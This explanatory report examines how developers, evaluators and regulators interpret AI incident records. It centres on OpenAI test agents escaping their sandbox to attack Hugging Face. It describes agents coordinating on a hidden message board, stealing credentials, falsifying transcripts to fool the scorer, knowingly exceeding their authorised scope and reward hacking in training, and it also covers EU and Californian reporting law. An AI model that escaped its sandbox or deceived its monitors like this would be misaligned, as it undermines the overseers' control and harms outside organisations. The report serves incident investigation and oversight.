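# Why AI developers and regulators reach opposite conclusions from the same incident and evaluation records

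## What is in an incident or evaluation record, and where can two readings part?

An AI incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what anyone authorised it to do. An AI evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do or tends to do. Both produce a record, made up of the logs, transcripts, scores and written reports that people keep. Several kinds of reader may use it. The developer is the company that built the system. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests systems or investigates incidents, usually without legal powers. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer or its product. Sometimes an affected company, whose computers the system reached, also reads the record. A reading is any conclusion that one of them draws from the record. Two readings diverge when they cannot both be right, or when they call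 for opposite action.

Many of the hard cases concern agents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that works towards a goal by using tools such as a web browser, running in a loop, and choosing each next step without waiting for a person. Testers normally run agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside.

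### What people keep, and who sees it

Incident and evaluation records are built from logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* uses "log" for any record that comes out of running an AI system, including the instructions, the model's replies, its calls to tools, what the tools sent back, timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the stored text of one run, and it often includes the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, consider that reasoning especially important because signs of intent often appear there before any action does. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that what a model writes does not always match the process that produced its action. Two readers can therefore disagree about whether a sentence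 in the chain of thought is evidence of the model's intent.

Evaluations add a score, often just pass or fail, that leaves out much of what the transcript shows. An agent may fail because it made a typo or because it deleted a whole branch of someone's code, and both failures count the same. It may also pass by reward hacking, which means passing in a way the test's designers did not intend, such as copying the fix from the later history of the project it was supposed to repair. The scoring can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 models got right on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so anyone with only the published score would have underestimated these models by about half.

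The record also includes documents that people write from the logs. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, summarizing its tests and safeguards, and some also write longer reports arguing that a particular risk is low. Others must use these documents as records, but they are already partly readings of the evidence, because the developer chose what to include. The same is true of incident reports. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should name the exact system version and the tools involved and include a redacted activity log, while the developer keeps the complete logs for investigators who ask. Keeping complete logs costs money and reduces privacy. When they wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers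 had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. An investigator who asks for logs six weeks after an incident may therefore find that none exist.

Access to these records is uneven. The developer can see everything it kept. An affected company has its own server logs, which show what arrived but not the reasoning behind it. Third-party evaluators see what the developer agrees to share. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the nonprofit evaluator METR then said that a proper investigation would need to include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

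Regulators depend largely on what the law requires companies to hand over. In Europe, information about the most capable models goes mainly to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. The Act requires some of these developers to report serious incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) distinguish such mandatory reports from voluntary ones and from "citizen" reports, which journalists, watchdogs and members of the public file.

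The public mostly gets the citizen kind of record. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and editors build mainly from news stories, and found tagged official responses for only 48. McGregor (2026), the database's founder, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies stay silent because a court may later order them to give any detailed record of a harm to people suing them. Many companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labelled as incidents.

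### Five steps from a record to a decision

To reach a decision from a record, a reader has to determine what happened, what caused it, what kind of event it was, how serious it was, and what should be done. Two readers can disagree on any of these questions. An invented log makes the possible disagreements easier to see.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a broken program to repair in a sandbox. The program must pass twenty tests. The instructions let the agent fetch software through an internal package server and forbid any other outside contact. The log then runs:

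- 14:02. The agent starts work. Three of the twenty tests fail.
- 14:31. The agent writes in its reasoning that another company's website probably has the missing answers, and that the package server may pass requests on to it.
- 14:33. The agent sends a request to that website through the package server, logs in with a password it found in a settings file, and downloads a file.
- 14:35 to 14:39. No entries; the sandbox restarted.
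- 14:41. All twenty tests pass. The automatic score is a pass.

Two readers can disagree about what happened when part of the record is missing. An inspector from the regulator thinks the agent copied the answers from the file, while an engineer at the developer thinks it never opened the file and found the repair itself. The record lacks the minutes that would show who is right. Such gaps are common. In the Hugging Face case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes small pieces missing from most of the transcripts, partly because the computing environments had reset.

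*What caused it?* Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups, and the invented log contains a possible cause in each. Training may have rewarded the agent for passing by any means, which they would call a system factor. The contextual factors are a package server that forwarded requests and a password that somebody left in a settings file. The agent may also have treated permission to use the package server as permission to access anything the server could reach. They would call this a cognitive error, meaning an observable flaw in how an agent handles its task. The term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. These explanations could all be true together, so readers can disagree about which one mattered.

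Readers disagree more sharply about the system's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. The 14:31 entry fits both, and the remedy depends on which one it was. A simple filter that holds back destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model bent on subversion would work around it.

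The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, but stopped doing so once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Because the ten cases were hand-picked, they don't show how often such explanations are right. The essay also warns that a real case of misalignment would be especially hard to prove, since reasonable observers start out sceptical. The list does support running an event again with one thing changed. Here the developer could add a sentence forbidding outside websites even through the package server. If the agent then stays inside, misunderstanding becomes the more likely explanation. The developer can only run this test if it saved the files as they were at the time and the outside website still responds the same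 way.

*What class of event is it?* The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "AI hazard" for those that could plausibly do so. The AI Incident Database also counts near harm as an incident. So if the download damaged nothing, two people can read the log correctly and still class the event differently, as a hazard under the first definition or an incident under the second. Legal definitions are narrower still, and they also differ from one another. Dixon and Frase found that conflicting definitions of harm already made the two main public databases hard to compare. A developer may also have to decide whether the run crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become due. Readers can disagree about that too, since one may see an agent that can break into other companies'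 systems where another sees an agent that can type in a password.

Two readers can also disagree about how serious an incident is. One may consider it minor because the damage was limited to one small file, while the other may be more concerned about what the agent would do with a settings file that contained more. Test conditions complicate this, because evaluators often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure what the model can do without them. The engineer can fairly point out that the product customers use has those filters on, and the inspector can fairly answer that the event took place inside the company, where they were off. At OpenAI, the filters against cyberattacks were off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no remit to check.

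Two readers can also disagree about what should be done. The engineer wants to repair the package server and resume testing that afternoon, while the inspector wants all such tests stopped until someone has established the cause. They could agree on every earlier point and still disagree here if one would act on a one-in-twenty chance of something worse and the other would act only if it were more likely than not. The probability at which a reader would act is that reader's decision threshold. Readers can also agree on an action while disagreeing about the facts. The engineer and the inspector may both want the password changed by evening, even if they never settle whether the agent opened the file.

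### Disagreements that only look like divergence

Often the two sides have different records. The inspector may have a two-page incident report and the engineer the whole log, and both could be reasoning well from what they have. This is normal when a company and its critics argue in public. For a review in 2025, for example, METR had internal Anthropic documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, none of which an outside reader could consult. Giving both sides the same material would show whether they really disagree.

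A disagreement caused by a simple error can also be mistaken for a real divergence, which remains after both sides have corrected their mistakes. While studying the Hugging Face logs, METR at first thought the label "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned on a later visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. One of METR's draft figures also left out a large amount of data for some time. Any dispute over these points would have ended once METR corrected them.

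An apparent disagreement is hardest to tell from a real one when a side misstates its own view. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to their liability. This is sensible, but it means a company's paperwork could contain a new requirement where its engineers would have written "harm". A regulator who saw only the paperwork might conclude that the company thought the event harmless, when the company had read it much as the regulator did. Evaluators also face pressure. METR disclosed that its awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Internal documents from the time are the best check on whether a side has stated its real view, but outsiders seldom have them.

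### How far two records can be the same

Two parties who say they looked at "the same evidence" may mean the same event, the same files, or the same summary of the files. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 has two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. METR (2026) reviewed each separately, having seen an unredacted text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different Anthropic report, drew on a version with five passages that the public one lacks. Readers of the public version can't tell how much those passages matter.

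The Hugging Face investigation had unusually good access, but its records were still filtered, incomplete and in places false. OpenAI set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so the agents in it were bound to look like intruders. The investigators got a broader set only on a later visit, when they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by whether the agent had used a particular shared message board. The two sets overlapped, and METR estimates that the roughly 1,300 transcripts in total cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had faked, on a small scale, as experiments.

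METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, which paraphrases some of the others, so its readers see less of the original wording than METR did. This could affect judgments about the agents' intent, which depend heavily on exact wording, though it may not matter for questions about timing.

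The investigators had not read most of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so METR relied heavily on AI assistants to search and summarise them. METR found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-sounding description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, so someone who read only the summary would have had a milder account of the incident than someone who read the transcript.

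## What did OpenAI and outside investigators conclude from the Hugging Face logs?

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a routine test. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it to an automatic scorer. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's makers did not intend this and estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible.

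OpenAI meant the agents to work without contact with one another or the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them traded messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from July 11 to July 13. They ran commands on its servers, obtained passwords and keys, and copied private data and code. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

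At first, neither company had enough of the record to know what had happened. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that it began investigating on July 19 because of an alert about its own systems, which nothing yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could not tell that they were investigating the same incident until they compared their evidence.

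### What were the agents after?

According to Hugging Face, the agents came looking for solutions to their tests. That is a natural conclusion to draw from its own server logs alone, because the agents took private files belonging to CyberGym, a security test much like ExploitGym.

In the introduction to its report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Later in the report, it says more harshly that the agents were not trying to do the task as intended and "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

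METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated together and published on the same day as OpenAI. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. ("Wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning.) The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task in the set, and another soon confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

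OpenAI had never installed that check. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the report's three authors, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that, as a result, within four hours the agents had a cheat that would have worked, and then spent days looking for ways to hide it from the scorer.

METR also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model tagged 97 of them with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or in transcripts of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and thinks the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent could seek an earlier transcript for the answer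 in it or for clues about the scoring. For example, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for hidden logs of earlier attempts at its own task, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new.

The three accounts overlap a good deal. OpenAI's "byproduct" explanation is compatible with either motive if "solve" means "get a passing score", but OpenAI's own later pages contradict it if "solve" means doing the task as set. Hugging Face's and METR's accounts differ only on which motive came first, and OpenAI's remark about finding solutions online supports Hugging Face's. METR's reading seems better supported overall, because it explains why agents that could already calculate the flag kept going, but the 60% figure is too rough to settle the question.

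Which motive comes first affects the remedy. A developer can block access to the answers if its agents mainly aim to get them, but if they mainly aim to fool whatever checks their work, the developer also has to doubt its own transcripts.

The two reports seem to contradict each other. At least 96 of the transcripts METR received contain false records of commands. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the entry shows a different word that the agent had planted. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR received. But METR guesses that a scorer reading transcripts would have used the same ones METR was given, in which case the statements conflict. Comparing one of these transcripts with the log that OpenAI's monitors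 received for the same run would settle the question.

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to deceive automatic checks and only rarely tried to deceive people. METR adds that its searches could have missed stronger cases.

### Security, alignment or incident response

OpenAI draws separate lessons for security, alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) and incident response. The lessons are compatible, since better performance in any of these areas might have prevented the attack, but they assign responsibility to different people and require different fixes.

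OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software and used indirect routes out of the test environment. Its remedy is to add several independent barriers, so that the failure of one no longer exposes everything else.

On alignment, it describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The July attack may well have needed an unusual combination of conditions, but OpenAI's own evidence makes "outlier" hard to accept without qualification, because training had already rewarded the behaviour behind the attack. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind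 of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Over one of those runs, out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication also increased.

OpenAI's best counterargument is an experiment it ran after the incident. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is reassuring about the products, but less so about internal tests, which lacked those protections and were where the incident took place.

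METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. Only OpenAI has both reviewed the record and published conclusions on these questions.

OpenAI staff also read the early signs differently. On May 26 an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

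Agents had gained administrator control of that service the day before. OpenAI's responders discovered this on July 5, after the service broke down under the agents' traffic. They took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant, although responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

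OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have misjudged what the agents were doing, which would be a factual mistake, or they may have understood it and thought it tolerable in a test of hacking ability, which would be a high decision threshold. Knowing what happened in July also makes the June advice look worse than it did at the time. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

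OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for pausing activity. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the July records already contained a warning that nobody was reading.

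### How grave was it?

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation, and a critical shift for security in general. It also stresses that the attack did not affect customer data and that the main model was a prototype. The joint report by METR and Redwood describes in great detail what the agents did but makes no forecast. Its scope did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

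Cotra has gone further, in what she stresses are her personal opinions. She judges that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those hacks typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She also expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company, from which they could eventually gain control of it.

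Cotra's comparison shows how much the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their cheating had grown in half a year, which the word "outlier" leaves out. But someone could accept every fact in the METR report and still reject her forecast. There is no agreed scale for measuring "half of the way", and the forecast assumes another jump of similar size. Cotra herself says that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

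### How far did they have the same record?

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August, four more than they had planned. The extra visits changed their conclusions because the record kept growing.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete their first set of transcripts was by picking random messages from the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back to work on a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts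 of the transcripts, so METR's report would have missed this if it had published its second draft.

The two sides had nearly the same record of the agents' actions between July 7 and July 13. But OpenAI had chosen those dates, and only OpenAI had the training runs and the records of its own response. METR could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI says it closed off its own researchers' access to the model after the incident, so neither side could rerun it with one condition changed.

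OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted redactions covers how the research model was trained and used, which a reader would need to know to judge the cause. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outsiders can't tell how much the tone changed without seeing the earlier drafts.

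METR took no fee, but it read the logs using free computing credits from OpenAI, which it values at about $400,000. It therefore depended on the company under investigation for the computing it needed to examine the evidence.

All of this was voluntary. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this level of detail in the United States, though whether EU law required it to report the incident to the authorities is a separate question. METR could only ask for the training records, while an investigator with the legal powers some people propose could have demanded them.

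### An AI model as the reader

METR searched and summarised the transcripts using AI assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The assistants went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check this work but often had to accept it without verification. METR says it could not have investigated so much material in the time available without the assistants.

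The assistants made some plain mistakes. One reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception also missed the falsified commands.

The assistants were also too trusting, which is harder to correct for. One had played down the deception in the malicious change to a Hugging Face project. When METR asked a second assistant to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it, even though those agents were attackers too.

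METR worries that the assistants made the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their teamwork too impressive. The first error would make the incident seem less serious and the second more serious, and METR can't say what the net effect is. It also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in some of its analysis, although it noticed no instance of this.

The assistants' figures also depend on how strictly they interpreted a question. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Two readers could therefore cite different figures while agreeing about what each agent did.

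OpenAI faces the same difficulty. It says it studied misalignment in millions of past runs, far more than its staff could read, so its statements about rising trends in training presumably depend on automated reading too.

### A faulty test, or a model that knew better?

Anthropic in July and Meta in August also disclosed incidents, and both cited misconfigured tests. That explanation may be correct and still leave open what the model understood. People can set up a test wrongly, and the model can still knowingly exceed its task in those conditions. The Hugging Face logs contain good evidence for both.

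The faults in the test clearly mattered. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

The impossible task gave agents a reason to look elsewhere, but METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond these limits. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to.

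A few agents held back. One stayed out of the attack because it looked malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged that this would manipulate a real person. These agents were in the same faulty test as the rest, so the faults alone can't explain why the others carried on.

METR looked for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say what share of the 700 attackers knew. Ezell and colleagues also warn that an agent's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its action. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have taken messages on the board as instructions. Such an agent could have known that it was leaving its original task and still have treated the new one as legitimate.

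In other cases, such as Anthropic's and Meta's, a reader would first need the exact instructions, to see whether they ruled out what the model did, and then the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. If the instructions said that every machine within reach was part of the exercise, and the model repeated this before attacking one, the fault would lie mostly with the test. If the model wrote that the machine belonged to a real company and attacked it anyway, there would still be a problem in the model after the test was fixed.

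Rerunning the event would provide more evidence, but one rerun isn't enough. If the developer makes the task solvable and the model behaves, the model may only have lost its reason to cheat. A second rerun should therefore keep the task impossible and state the boundary more plainly, to test whether the model then respects it. OpenAI's experiment with its product settings comes closest to this second test, but it changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the results can't show which change restrained the agents.

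## Why do companies and regulators disagree about whether an event must be reported?

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company sent no formal incident report when outside researchers said its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Both choices may have been lawful. The laws discussed here require companies to report only some cases of an AI system exceeding its instructions, and much of the disagreement is about which cases those are.

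### What each law makes reportable

In the EU, the duty falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 of the AI Act tells them to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

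- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are outcomes, so an agent could deceive its developer and break out of its sandbox without causing a serious incident, as long as none of those harms followed. But the word "indirectly" widens the definition. If an agent published a hospital's passwords and a criminal later used them to hurt patients, the leak could count as a serious incident.

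The Act does not specify how much harm counts as "serious". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry had widely criticised them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to clarify them, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which have their own reporting rules, not for general-purpose models. The draft lists an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns as one aim of reporting, and a regulator with that aim will want to hear about events that did little damage. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumes a single system failing on a single occasion. That assumption is a poor fit for events in which thousands of agents each did something small.

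The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI signed, sets out the detailed reporting rules for general-purpose models. It gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a "serious cybersecurity breach", ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The first report covers the basic facts. A root cause analysis can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

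The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four harms. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own wording. A company can therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of the four harms. A regulator can answer that breaches would hardly have their own deadline if they weren't reportable by themselves. The code doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't define a serious breach.

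It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies have to include a near miss in a report only if it belongs to a pattern that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident they are already reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident" and covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
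- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

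The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Only the deception clause can apply before any injury or huge property damage has occurred. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which caused neither as far as is publicly known, would probably qualify only under that clause.

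New York's RAISE Act had a broader test when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It counted a frontier model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as a "safety incident" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, though with a 72-hour reporting deadline. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover any of the events below.

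### Three events that fit badly

Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). They also found that some agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents were allowed to read the wiki but not to write on it, and that they found a way around that limit. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

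Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It says it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws, which is weaker than denying them.

OpenAI agents reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At a parliamentary hearing, the Australian government and OpenAI both described the delay in the case.

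The table applies the three tests then in force to the publicly known facts. "Unsettled" means a missing fact or an undefined word could change the answer.

| Event | EU AI Act: did one of the four harms follow? | EU code: was there a serious cybersecurity breach? | California: did agents deceive OpenAI in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Probably not. The best candidate is harm to property, if altered pages count and the harm was serious. | Unsettled. The agents got around a limit on posting, but OpenAI disputes that this was hacking. | Unsettled. Agents discussed hiding their activity; how much this adds to catastrophic risk is open. |
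| RubyGems | Probably not. No public account shows such harm. | Unsettled. It depends on whether agents exploited a flaw or only tried to. | Unsettled. The public accounts concern the registry and not OpenAI's own monitoring. |
| Medicare portal | Unsettled. It depends on what the files held and whether EU law protected the people in them. | Unsettled. Reaching non-public files looks like a breach, but "serious" has no definition. | Unsettled. Access to the files does not show whether agents deceived OpenAI. |

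The Medicare case also shows a gap in these definitions, none of which covers who must be told. EU reports go to the AI Office and to authorities in EU countries, and Californian reports go to a state agency, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the Australian government anything. A duty to tell it would have to come from Australian law or from an agreement between the company and the government.

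### The case for reporting less, and for reporting more

OpenAI says the activity on the wiki was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, had said the agents attempted a hack. OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation.

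OpenAI has a fair case that the wording of the rules did not require it to report the event. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and Constantin (2026) judges in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. If the agents did little damage and did not break into any systems, the event was at most a near miss.

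The argument from resemblance is weaker. The code lets a company combine similar serious incidents in one report if they fall within the same reporting period, but it doesn't exempt a serious incident because it resembles an earlier one. OpenAI also told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. If the behaviour "already reported" was that of the Hugging Face agents, which had also built themselves a message board, the two statements are hard to reconcile. Such a close resemblance could be the kind of pattern the code calls for in the later report. OpenAI could still point out that the code calls for patterns found in "post-market monitoring", which covers only models already on the market.

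OpenAI and the researchers had different records when they first disagreed in public. The researchers used the wiki's edits and public server logs. OpenAI had its own internal records but had not seen the researchers' report, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it before publication. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had by then known about the episode for weeks. If the event was reportable as a breach, the five-day reporting deadline had probably passed before the public heard of it.

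It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, discussed the episode on September 7 and said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have filed a report on the wiki after the story broke, which Euractiv did not count.

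Euractiv infers from the pattern of filings that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. Of the three OpenAI events it discusses, Hugging Face is the gravest and the only one it says the company reported. The inference is plausible, but three events are a small sample for inferring a policy.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission wants more information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said that the Commission receives incident reports but lacks an overall picture, that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. This is a good argument for a low reporting threshold. The wiki and RubyGems episodes may each look minor to the company that judges them one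 at a time, but an authority that saw both, along with similar events at other developers, might notice that agents were repeatedly using outside websites for their own purposes.

A low reporting threshold also creates problems. OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents in a single test, and a rule that covered every unauthorised web request would overwhelm the AI Office with reports. Each report also commits the company to a root cause analysis and regular updates. Although this work is a reason to limit what companies must report, it is a poor reason to stay silent in a doubtful case, because the first report can be short. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that a provider has to report only what it knows so far, in as much detail as the severity of the incident calls for.

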